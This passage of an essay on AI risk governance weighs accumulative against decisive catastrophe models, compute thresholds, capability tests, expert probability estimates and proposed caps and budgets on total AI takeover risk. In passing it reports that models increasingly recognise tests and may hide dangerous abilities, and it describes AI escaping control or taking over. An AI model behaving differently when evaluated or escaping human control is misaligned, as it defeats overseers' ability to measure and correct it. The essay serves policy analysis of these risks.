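Methods are even harder to take back. If researchers publish a better way to train models, or take it to another company, others can rebuild a model even after its developer has deleted every copy. Safety methods can spread the same way. In Gan's basic model, safety knowledge never wears out and lowers the hazard of every later system. A regulator that discouraged all publication would also slow the spread of safety methods.

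### Weaker models and identical copies

In Gan's formula, a training run that only matches the capability of existing models adds no step hazard, because F doesn't rise. This makes sense if the danger comes from reaching a new level of capability, but less sense if each run carries its own risk that the system ends up with dangerous goals.

Repeated training runs add little risk if the main danger is a flaw in a shared training method, because the flaw would probably have appeared in the first few runs. Developers use similar methods but different data and safeguards, so their runs are probably neither fully independent nor all exposed to the same flaw.

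A weaker model can also add risk through misuse. If the leading companies' models refuse to help build a biological weapon, a less capable model without that safeguard may give an attacker that help. The first such model adds much more risk than the tenth, because an attacker needs only one.

Copies of a model have even more in common than separate training runs do, because their weights are identical. They resemble Harrison and North's microbes, which all landed on the same planet. If a model has a 1% chance of having a dangerous flaw, the risk from that flaw cannot exceed 1%, however many copies are in use, so a regulator should not count each copy separately against the risk budget.

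More copies of a model can still make a failure worse, even though they don't make the model more likely to be flawed. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity has historically been resilient because it has many parts that fail for different reasons. If banks, hospitals and power companies all rely on the same model, one flaw can disrupt all of them at once and may turn what would have been a local accident into a catastrophe.

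### Harm that builds up

The discussion so far assumes that each activity either causes a catastrophe or leaves the world undamaged. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another possibility, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a shock that it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse. She compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor but which together may change the climate irreversibly.

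Her argument depends on the connections between economic, political and military systems. A failure in one can grow as it spreads to others, as when an overloaded power station shuts down and overloads its neighbours. She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which fabricated content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem would be serious by itself, but a society facing all of them would have fewer working institutions to deal with any one.

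If Kasirzadeh is right, AI is more like carbon dioxide in one respect, because the effects of past harm persist. But societies also repair damage, and her diagram of the process includes partial recoveries. Suppose AI does 3 points of damage a year and society repairs 10% of the total each year. The damage then levels off at 30 points. If collapse comes at 50, it never happens at these rates. If the repair rate then falls to 5%, the damage climbs towards 60 and passes 50 after about two decades, even though AI does no more harm each year than before.

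In that case, limiting the yearly rate of harm would work better than limiting the total, and protecting society's ability to repair itself might matter as much as either limit. Nobody knows where the threshold is. Kasirzadeh suggests looking for it through risk assessment, past trends, expert opinion and continuous monitoring, but leaves the task to others.

The harm would also be hard to measure in a single unit. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that the order of events can matter even in one person's conversations with a chatbot. A chatbot's request for personal information is more persuasive once the user trusts it. People also differ. In a study of adolescents that they cite, social media use was associated with better well-being for some, worse for others and little change for the rest. An hour of use therefore cannot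 play the role that a tonne of emissions plays in a carbon budget. Li and colleagues present these as mechanisms to investigate in chatbots and do not claim that repeated use is generally harmful.

Human influence could also shrink without any collapse. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises their account, in which AI systems replace people as workers and decision-makers, produce much of the culture and eventually do much of the governing. Institutions that no longer depend on people slowly stop serving them. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers may save money, and so may a ministry that lets AI assess benefit claims.

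*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, adds an earlier stage to this account. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems working alone. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people are still nominally in charge.

Losing influence is a catastrophe in the sense used here only if people cannot regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore separates how much influence people have now from the probability that they lose it permanently. A ministry that hands decisions to AI can take them back while it still has staff who know how to make them. Once those staff have retired without being replaced, it may no longer be able to, even if it still has full legal authority.

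Petr Jedlička objects that accounts like Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's include only the feedback that makes matters worse. These accounts describe a society heading for disaster without serious opposition, whereas people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. Resistance could slow or reverse the accumulation of harm. He also warns that the expectation of very powerful AI may cause major conflict before such systems arrive, so the reaction to AI could itself be dangerous.

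A forecast that leaves out people's resistance is incomplete, but people can only resist what they notice. Li and colleagues explain that slow harm is easy to miss because no single event draws attention to it and measuring the change takes long studies. It is also hard to tell whether a chatbot made someone isolated or an isolated person turned to a chatbot. People therefore seem much more likely to resist mass unemployment than a gradual loss of their ability to make decisions without AI.

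### One system that carries most of the risk

The opposing view, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, is that AI would destroy humanity's future in a single abrupt event. She quotes Toby Ord's claim that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) applies this view to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. He expects the total risk to jump when someone creates the first such system and then stop rising, because by then either the catastrophe has happened or a well-behaved superintelligence can prevent other catastrophes.

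If this is right, there is little budget to divide. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. That is a cumulative hazard of 0.69, more than six times what a 10% budget allows. He also guessed that safety research would lower the risk by about one percentage point a year, so a superintelligence would not fit within the budget until 2062. He calls both figures very uncertain. Bostrom reports that the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard catastrophe as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, and that they want a worldwide ban. A regulator who accepted either view would need a rule for when to allow a superintelligence, and dividing a budget among all other systems would achieve very little.

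Waiting for that system to become safe also carries risk, because other dangers continue in the meantime. McAleese uses Ord's estimate that the existential risk from natural disasters is only about 0.0001% a year. At that rate, delay is clearly worthwhile if each year of it lowers the risk from AI by a percentage point. It would stop being worthwhile if other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, added more than a percentage point of risk a year.

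A budget is most useful between these extremes, when many separate advances each carry a moderate risk. Gan's scenario is closer to the decisive view than its smooth formulas suggest, because three-quarters of the hazard comes in the last 3 of the 18 months. A regulator who divided a budget equally among the months would give those three a sixth of it. Bostrom's model has a single launch date, but even he notes that superintelligence may arrive through a continuous series of advances and deployments in many places.

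### Evidence for either view

Researchers could compare places that have used the same AI system for different lengths of time. If harm accumulates, a city whose hospitals and utilities have relied on a system for five years should cope worse with a cyberattack than a similar city that adopted it last year. If nearly all the risk comes from one future system, the extra four years should make little difference. The comparison would have to account for why some cities adopt AI earlier than others.

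If people took longer to restore services after each successive AI failure of similar size, this would also support the accumulative view. Ecosystems often take longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, and the same may be true of societies. Organisations could switch off their AI systems for a week to see whether staff can still do the work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends studies that follow the same systems over time, because people might otherwise not notice that they were losing control until they had already given up their authority.

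The decisive view would gain support if tests showed that the ability to escape human control rises suddenly from one generation of models to the next, while earlier accidents stay small and easy to repair. Decades of heavy AI use without a sudden catastrophe would count only weakly against it, because its supporters don't expect a catastrophe until a system is capable enough. If there were also no loss of resilience over those decades, that would count strongly against the accumulative view.

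Both views could be partly right. Li and colleagues note that accumulated harm may contribute to a later catastrophe, for example if a government that has lost public trust or its own experts fails to stop a dangerous training run. In Gan's formula, this would raise h and k for every later model, so the risk from each new system would depend on the damage earlier ones had done.

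## What could be measured in place of tonnes

No instrument measures cumulative hazard, so a regulator with a risk budget would have to measure something else and know how much hazard each unit of it adds. Candidates include computing power, test results and experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can count it, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers it a useful proxy for capability because it is linked to performance on tests.

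The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Under *Article 51* (European Commission), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer then has to test it for serious risks and report serious incidents. Technology's Legal Edge notes that developers can contest the presumption by showing that the model poses no systemic risk. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover.

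The law adds up all the computation used to train a model, but it counts each model separately. A company could train ten models with 9 × 10^24 operations each, or 9 × 10^25 in total, and none of them would cross the threshold. The rule therefore triggers scrutiny but does not limit the total amount of computation.

A regulator could instead cap the total number of computing operations that all developers use. But better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, so a fixed cap would allow increasingly capable systems. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. The error margins of the published estimates it collects range from 1.1 to 300.

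Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low estimate, a factor of about 1.6 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models that implies 2.7, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 6. The high estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The table shows how many operations would be needed after three years at each rate to match a run of 10^25 operations.

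| Source of the estimate | Yearly factor | Operations needed after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Study cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7 | 5 × 10^23 |
| Estimate cited in *From AGI to ASI* | 6 | 5 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 10^22 |
| MIRI | 60 | 5 × 10^19 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach holds the data and model size fixed, which leaves out gains that a regulator would need to count. MIRI's estimate measures the right quantity, the least compute anyone has needed to match an earlier capability, but it combines the results for different capability levels using subjective weights. Fits of this kind use only a handful of models, and Epoch AI notes that some have implied progress of 30,000 times a year. Epoch AI's own wide range seems the most sensible summary. Nobody could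 have calculated a carbon budget if the conversion from tonnes to warming were this unstable.

There are also reasons both to raise and to lower the EU threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold is meant to identify models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which is a reason to raise it as more models cross 10^25. But *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if developers can build a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute, a threshold meant to catch such models has to come down. Eventually one consumer graphics card might be enough to build one, and counting compute would no longer work. The law requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although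 experts and governments had urged one.

Even on a single day, some operations improve a model more than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. The experiments were far smaller than the largest real runs, so any estimate of the advantage at that scale is an extrapolation. If the advantage keeps growing with scale, an operation in a very large run should count for more than one in a small run.

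A compute cap could be more effective if the gains from better algorithms depend on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if developers have enough compute to exploit them, so capability eventually stagnates when compute stops growing. But the paper adds that researchers held to a fixed amount of compute might learn to make better use of small runs.

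Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Training compute also excludes the compute that a finished model uses to work through a problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this compute has become an important source of better performance.

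Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in late 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The experts disagreed about what role compute thresholds should play, but widely agreed that regulators should not use them alone to decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

### Weighting compute by autonomy and reach

A model that can act by itself on many other systems could do more damage than an equally large model in a sealed laboratory. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, accounts for this with a measure borrowed from banking. Bank regulators weight each asset by its riskiness and require more capital against riskier ones. Mehta's "effective compute-at-risk" weights a model's compute in a similar way:

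ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system seen so far. R is its reach, measured against the most widely deployed model.

Mehta's example is a research assistant that a laboratory uses internally. It took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. It can use many tools but can't deploy its own code, so A is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes code that feeds into other systems, so R is 0.15. The score is 3.15 × 10^25.

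The laboratory has disclosed only part of what the assistant can do, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. The regulator uses these upper values and gets 6.4 × 10^25, which puts the model in the strictest tier, starting at 5 × 10^25. A laboratory that discloses less faces tighter rules. The laboratory has also logged 1,680 hours of attempts to make the model misbehave, but its own staff did most of that work, so the hours count as only 588 of the required 1,000. The laboratory must disconnect the assistant from other systems until independent auditors have examined it. These thresholds are illustrative.

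The score works better for ranking systems than for a budget. A is relative, so if another company built a system twice as autonomous, the assistant's autonomy score and ECAR would both halve even though the assistant had not changed. Scores from different years therefore can't be added together. If one model has ten times the compute of another and a tenth of the reach, the formula also scores them as equally risky, but nobody has evidence for that trade-off. Because the factors are multiplied, a completely isolated model would score near zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value of R for very capable models.

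Companies would have reason to choose favourable values for A and R, just as banks have chosen favourable assumptions about their assets. Mehta proposes outside audits and standard tables for assigning the values. These would make scores more consistent but would not show how much hazard a weighted operation adds.

### Capability scores and company thresholds

Tests of what a model can do avoid the problem of algorithmic progress, because a dangerous skill counts the same however little compute a developer used to produce it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, to estimate models' capability on a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index also combines benchmark results into one score.

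A single score can hide the abilities that matter most. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the index in September 2026, 166, and led on mathematics but not on software engineering. A regulator worried about AI systems that improve themselves would care more about software engineering. No one knows how much hazard ten more points would add, either. In Gan's scenario, most of the hazard comes near the top of the capability range, so a point there would use up far more of a budget than a point lower down.

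AI companies use capability tests to decide when a model needs more safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and sets out what the company will do if a model may have it. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models could help a novice build such a weapon.

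These thresholds can prompt action before anyone has estimated a probability. But a yes-or-no threshold counts no risk from a model just below it, even if ten companies each run such a model for years. It also doesn't measure the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A company can also change its own framework. Mehta notes that early versions of Anthropic's policy included commitments to pause or halt, and that a 2026 rewrite replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

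The tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. Carbon dioxide measurements don't have this problem, because the gas doesn't behave differently when it is measured.

The danger from an AI system depends on its goals as well as its abilities. *AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) groups agency, long-range planning and strategic awareness as "Property X", and compares it to the carbon emissions of a power system. In this analogy, general capability corresponds to generating capacity, so the world could have plenty of capable AI with little Property X, just as it could have plenty of power with low emissions. The paper acknowledges that Property X has no agreed definition or direct measure. Its ratings run from "none/low" for AlphaFold, which predicts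 the shapes of proteins, to "high" for Gato, which performs many kinds of task. Such ratings can help to identify risky designs, but they can't be added up and subtracted from a budget.

### Asking for the probability directly

Expert estimates need no conversion, because they are already probabilities. The table compares several prominent ones.

| Source | Event | Period | Probability | Cumulative hazard |
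| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project | Irreversible AI takeover | An 18-month takeoff at full speed | 75% | 1.39 |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting group | Takeover by misaligned AI | Until 2100 | 25% | 0.29 |
| Surveys of AI researchers, higher median | Human extinction or similar disempowerment | Usually unspecified | 10% | 0.11 |
| Surveys of AI researchers, lower median | Human extinction or similar disempowerment | Usually unspecified | 5% | 0.05 |

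The highest hazard is 27 times the lowest. That spread is small compared with the spread in estimates of microbial growth on Mars, but the rows describe different events. The AI Futures Project's figure is conditional on a full-speed takeoff, whereas Samotsvety's also covers futures without one. The two estimates may not conflict, because a 75% risk during takeoff would mean a 25% risk by 2100 if such a takeoff had a one-in-three chance of happening by then and there were no risk otherwise.

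The figures also come from different procedures. Samotsvety combined the forecasts of members with good records on other questions, though nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. Researchers who took the surveys gave a percentage, usually without much time to think about it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the 75% figure "for the sake of example", as the number a panel of assessors might reach.

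The wording of the question also affects the estimates. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers led by Katja Grace, the median answer was 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 10% when the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered the two questions, but the result suggests that many of them did not work out their answers carefully.

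For regulation, the AI Futures Project proposes a more demanding procedure. Several outside organisations would get the same access to an AI company as its employees, and each would estimate the risk from that company over a specific future period. The government would then take a weighted average. If three assessors with equal weight estimate 1%, 5% and 30%, the average is 12%. If the company persuades the most worried assessor to say 10% instead, the average falls to about 5%, even though the company has made nothing safer. Using the middle estimate would prevent this, but it would also ignore a well-founded warning from one assessor.

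The assessors would also have to agree on when a takeover has happened. The AI Futures Project suggests early signs, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, or late ones, such as a billion deaths. By the time the late signs appear, governments may have lost the power to intervene. The early signs are more useful but vaguer, and assessors who used them would estimate higher probabilities.

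### Models of particular harms

Breaking a harm into steps can make an estimate easier to check. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists, biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters about the risk of human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. With safeguards on AI models and screening of synthetic DNA orders, the median expert expected it to fall to 0.4%.

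These answers could be used directly in a budget. The AI ability adds about 1.2 percentage points of risk a year, so a 10% budget for this harm would last nearly nine years. With the safeguards, it adds only 0.1 points a year, so the budget would last about a century. But the numbers are still judgements, and an epidemic of that size would be far less severe than human extinction.

The non-profit SaferAI built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in the same year. They split each attack into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts, and language models simulating experts, linked these factors to scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks. For example, if ten groups each make five attempts a year and 1% succeed, there is one success every two years. If AI raises the attempts to eight each and the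 success rate to 2%, there are 1.6 successes a year. These models are perhaps the closest AI researchers have come to a TCRE, since they convert a test score into expected harm.

Cybersecurity researchers can check such a model against real attacks, but nobody can do this for an AI takeover. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes two other recent efforts, which adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation, but finds that the use of established risk methods on advanced AI is still limited.

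*CENTRY* would instead estimate a system's risk continuously from its behaviour. It acknowledges that these risks generally can't be observed directly, and would have the method learn from a database of past behaviour whose causes investigators have established. That could work for frequent, small failures, but the database would contain no examples of a catastrophe that could happen only once.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has published a Frontier Risk Report based on information from several leading companies. The AI Futures Project calls it encouraging that the companies shared this information, but notes that the report contains no quantitative risk estimates. A regulator could use the report's findings as evidence about safeguards, but could not deduct them from a budget.

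### Whether rough numbers help

Mehta argues that even an imperfect estimate is useful if a company has to write it down, accept stricter controls when it is high and let outsiders review it. A statement that risk is "moderate" is hard to dispute, but if a company estimates a 2% chance of a specific event over the next year, others can identify which step of the calculation they disagree with. Gan, for example, could test the AI Futures Project's judgements only because the project had stated them as numbers.

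Critics worry that the numbers will look more reliable than they are. Mehta takes seriously the objection that his scores are "estimates layered on estimates" and may provide false assurance. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' study generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and that companies trying to stay below a threshold may underestimate their risk, deliberately or not.

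The AI Futures Project favours risk estimates in principle, because compute and capability are imperfect proxies for danger, but it acknowledges that companies will press assessors for low figures. A government could press for high ones to punish a company it dislikes. Bias would be hard to prove in either case, because the estimate is a judgement. An auditor can much more easily establish whether a company has exceeded its compute limit.

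The critics are right about budgets, but their argument is weaker against using numbers to compare options. An assessor whose estimates are all five times too high will still correctly rank a cautious plan as safer than a reckless one. But a budget based on those estimates would run out about five times too soon. Estimates that are five times too low would let companies take far more risk than society had agreed to accept.

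A cap can be useful without a precise estimate of the risk if every credible estimate is well above it. Similarly, Switzerland's climate plans for 1.5 °C exceed its fair share of fossil emissions under every rule tested. The lowest median in the table is 5%, so a government that would accept a total risk of only 1% has reason to act before the experts agree. But if it would accept 10%, it has to know which of them is right.

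## Proposed limits on total AI risk and how they would be shared

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have set limits that might apply to AI, and economists have calculated how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. Their figures differ enormously, partly because they are answers to different questions.

### How large a total?

Under US Federal Aviation Administration rules, a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

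That standard limits the rate of accidents but not the total number. A fleet that flew 100 million hours a year could have one such accident every ten years on average, and a fleet twice as large could have two in the same period. Aviation can tolerate this because other aircraft keep flying after a crash and investigators can learn from the wreckage. If the world ran a single AI system under the same limit for a century, the risk of catastrophe would be about 0.09%, but with a thousand systems whose failures were independent, it would be 58%.

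Economists start from AI's benefits when judging how much risk to accept. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity each year it is used. Another year of use is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual consumption (10% divided by 1%). What Americans pay to reduce their risk of death implies that they value it at about six times their annual consumption. This ratio rises as people grow richer, and they should stop using the AI when it reaches ten.

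How soon that happens depends on γ, the rate at which extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, consume 55 times as much as before and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the AI is twice as dangerous, at 2% a year, the ratio of growth to risk falls to five, and they should never start. Jones describes both danger rates as made up.

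He finds one important exception. If AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives, people should accept much larger risks, because they would be risking years of life to gain more years. Extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner consider a planner who chooses once between keeping the economy growing at 1.75% a year and letting AI take over, which raises growth to 30% but carries some chance that everyone dies at once. The table shows the largest risk the planner should accept, with future benefits discounted at 3% a year, next to the totals from Jones's model.

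| γ | Jones, danger of 1% a year | *The Economics of p(doom)*, single gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 45% |
| 1.5 | Not calculated | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 2% | Not calculated |

The two models give nearly the same acceptable risk when γ is 1, but their results differ by a factor of thousands when γ is 2. Most of the gap comes from the different values they use for being alive. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum, and their results are consistent with a present level of about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Replacing 430 with Jones's figure of six in the same calculation raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

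It isn't obvious which valuation to use. Some evidence supports Jones's, but that evidence concerns small risks to individuals. Growiec and Prettner point out that people may accept a risk of their own death more readily than the same risk of human extinction, since someone who dies can leave children behind. They also warn that the decision may fall to a few political leaders and chief executives who are unusually willing to take risks.

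Discounting causes a further problem. In another version of the model, the annual risk of extinction rises with consumption towards a permanent maximum. With γ at 1.5, the planner should accept a maximum of about 0.009%, even though this makes extinction almost certain within 50,000 years, because at a discount rate of 3% people that far in the future count for practically nothing. Anyone who wants to limit the risk over humanity's whole future, as Ord does, therefore can't use this kind of calculation to set a total.

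It is easier to agree on spending for safety than on an acceptable total risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of roughly $10 million that Americans implicitly place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. In most of the cases he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight.

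### A cap of 1% a month

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that the US government limit how much existential risk each AI company may run, for example to 1% a month. This was the most ambitious of its four options for slowing American AI development. The simplest was a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models. The government could also require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, or bar them from using models less than about nine months old to automate AI research.

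The 1% comes from a target of about 40% risk for the whole takeoff, the period in which AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. The 40% is an illustrative estimate of what the United States could achieve by itself while staying ahead of China, and the group does not call it acceptable.

A short calculation reproduces the monthly figure. A 40% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511. Three leading companies would each get a third of that, or 0.170. Spread over the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff, each company's share is 0.0095 a month, or roughly 1%.

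However, companies that slow down to meet the cap will take longer than 18 months, and other companies may join the leading three. The table shows the total risk if every company uses its full allowance, with each allowance treated as a hazard of 0.01 a month.

| Companies | Length of takeoff | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 18 months | 42% |
| 3 | 30 months | 59% |
| 5 | 18 months | 59% |
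| 5 | 30 months | 78% |

To keep the total at 40% over 30 months, each of the three companies could run a risk of only 0.57% a month. The AI Futures Project would set the monthly maximum above 1%, because it expects the early months to carry less risk than the later ones. That makes sense if companies stay well below the maximum early on, but otherwise the total will exceed 40%.

The group acknowledges that its limit of 1% a month is enormously high by aviation standards. Per hour, it is about 14,000 times the limit for a catastrophic aircraft failure. But the group thinks companies might find even this limit extremely difficult to meet, because models would be improving so quickly. For example, a company would need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and rules to ensure that managers followed those plans.

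The AI Futures Project nevertheless considers a risk cap the best of its four options, if governments carry it out well. Unlike a limit on computing power, which only slows a company down, a risk cap also gives the company a reason to withdraw a model that misbehaves, or to use a method that is ten times less efficient but safer.

The group's reservations are mostly about the outside assessors who would estimate each company's risk. The assessors would have to be competent, and the government would have to take their estimates seriously. Because they would look only at the coming period, a company could score well while neglecting research that makes much later models safe. They might also overlook the danger that a rival steals or copies a company's model. The group recommends starting with simpler rules that are harder to game, because it worries that a badly run assessment system could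 displace them.

### Why a ceiling is not a budget

A monthly cap is a risk ceiling, which limits the hazard rate at every moment but not the total risk, just as a speed limit doesn't restrict how far anyone drives. A risk budget limits the total.

Gan's scenario caps the combined hazard from three companies at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% each. Over 30 months, that allows a cumulative hazard of 1.476, so the cap guarantees only that the risk of catastrophe stays below about 77%. That is slightly more than the 75% expected at full speed with no rules.

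The actual risk could be much lower, because a company that has to meet the ceiling with its most dangerous model will be well below it most of the time. In Gan's simulations of one such plan, the total is between 2% and 8%. But the total depends on how the hazard changes from month to month, which the ceiling doesn't control.

A budget for the same 30 months would limit the total directly. If governments would accept a total risk of 10%, each of the three companies could run a risk of about 0.12% a month, less than an eighth of the AI Futures Project's example. But a company could save its allowance for two years and then use it all in a single month, leaving assessors no time to discover that they had underestimated the danger. Governments could prevent this by setting a monthly ceiling as well as a budget.

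A ceiling is simpler to enforce than a budget because an assessor only has to compare each month's estimate with a fixed number. With a budget, someone has to keep a running total for every company and forecast how many more months and companies there will be, and that kind of forecast failed for Mars.

### Can a government keep both a ceiling and a deadline?

A government that slows its own companies may worry about losing its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Gan therefore adds a deadline to the ceiling. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so the takeoff can last at most 30 months.

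Both promises can hold only if safety research reduces the hazard fast enough. Without any safety research, just running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve the hazard nearly six times to bring it within the limit.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so Gan uses the rate he fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements. At that rate, a laboratory that used all its computing power for safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total, which is within the 30 months. If research were only half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and the government would have to break one of its two promises. Whatever rule it adopts, the government can keep both only if productivity is at least 0.57 (17.2/30) of the assumed rate.

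Even at 0.57, the laboratory would have no computing power left to develop new models. Gan therefore tests a plan that includes development. The laboratory does only safety research for the first 12 months, then follows the 18-month path it would have taken at full speed. Computing power quadruples during those first 12 months, so the laboratory needs only an eighth of it for development instead of half, and uses the rest for safety.

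This plan fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At exactly 0.69, total risk under the plan is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. If safety research is as productive as assumed, total risk under the plan is 2%. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not show whether any plan would work.

This safer plan would leave customers without AI services from the laboratory for 30 months. They would lose only 13% of the value of five years of services, because most of that value comes later, when the models are better and computing power is more plentiful. A government that could rule out productivity below the assumed level could choose a plan with seven and a half months of pure safety research, which would reduce the loss to 4.1%. That plan would only just meet the ceiling, with a risk of 8% at the assumed productivity.

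If the government kept the ceiling and gave up the deadline, slower safety research would mean longer delays. Gan simulates a laboratory that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling. At the assumed productivity of safety research, the laboratory falls a year behind where it would be at full speed. It falls 25 months behind at half that productivity and 52 months behind at a quarter.

All of these figures depend on the strong assumptions that laboratories obey the rules, assessors measure the hazard correctly, and computing power keeps growing even when companies can't sell its output. The last is hard to believe of a company with no customers for two and a half years. The plan also relies on early safety research still protecting much more capable models. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, research would have to be more productive than Gan assumes.

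The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 are fractions of a productivity that Gan inferred from one group's illustrative guesses, so they are of little use as predictions. The more general result is that a government can't promise both a low ceiling and a short delay without evidence on how well safety research works. With a carbon budget, people can calculate how many tonnes remain without knowing how quickly solar panels will improve.

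### Who gets the allowances?

The most egalitarian proposal for sharing a total, a 2016 scheme of "risk contracts", would give each person alive an allowance for a one-in-a-quadrillion (10^-15) risk of destroying the world. Anyone planning something that might do so would first have to buy enough allowances, much as a power company buys permits to emit carbon dioxide. If the buyer might break the rules, the seller would have to count that possibility against the amount sold.

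With about 7.4 billion people alive in 2016, the allowances add up to a total risk of about 7 in a million. A company that wanted to run a 1% risk for one month would need ten trillion allowances, more than a thousand times as many as exist.

The scheme also covers AI systems that build other AI systems. A successor's risk would count against the allowance of the system that built it, so even a long chain could not exceed the original amount. If each successor gets half its predecessor's allowance, and one unit of safety work halves a system's risk, then each generation needs one more unit of work than the last. The total work grows roughly with the square of the number of generations.

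Equal allowances are in one way easier to defend for AI than for carbon dioxide, because extinction would kill everyone, wherever they lived. People who sold their allowances would also be paid for the danger that companies impose on them. But people who refused to sell would face the same danger without being paid. An initial allowance of one in a quadrillion is also arbitrary, and somebody still has to decide how much total risk is acceptable.

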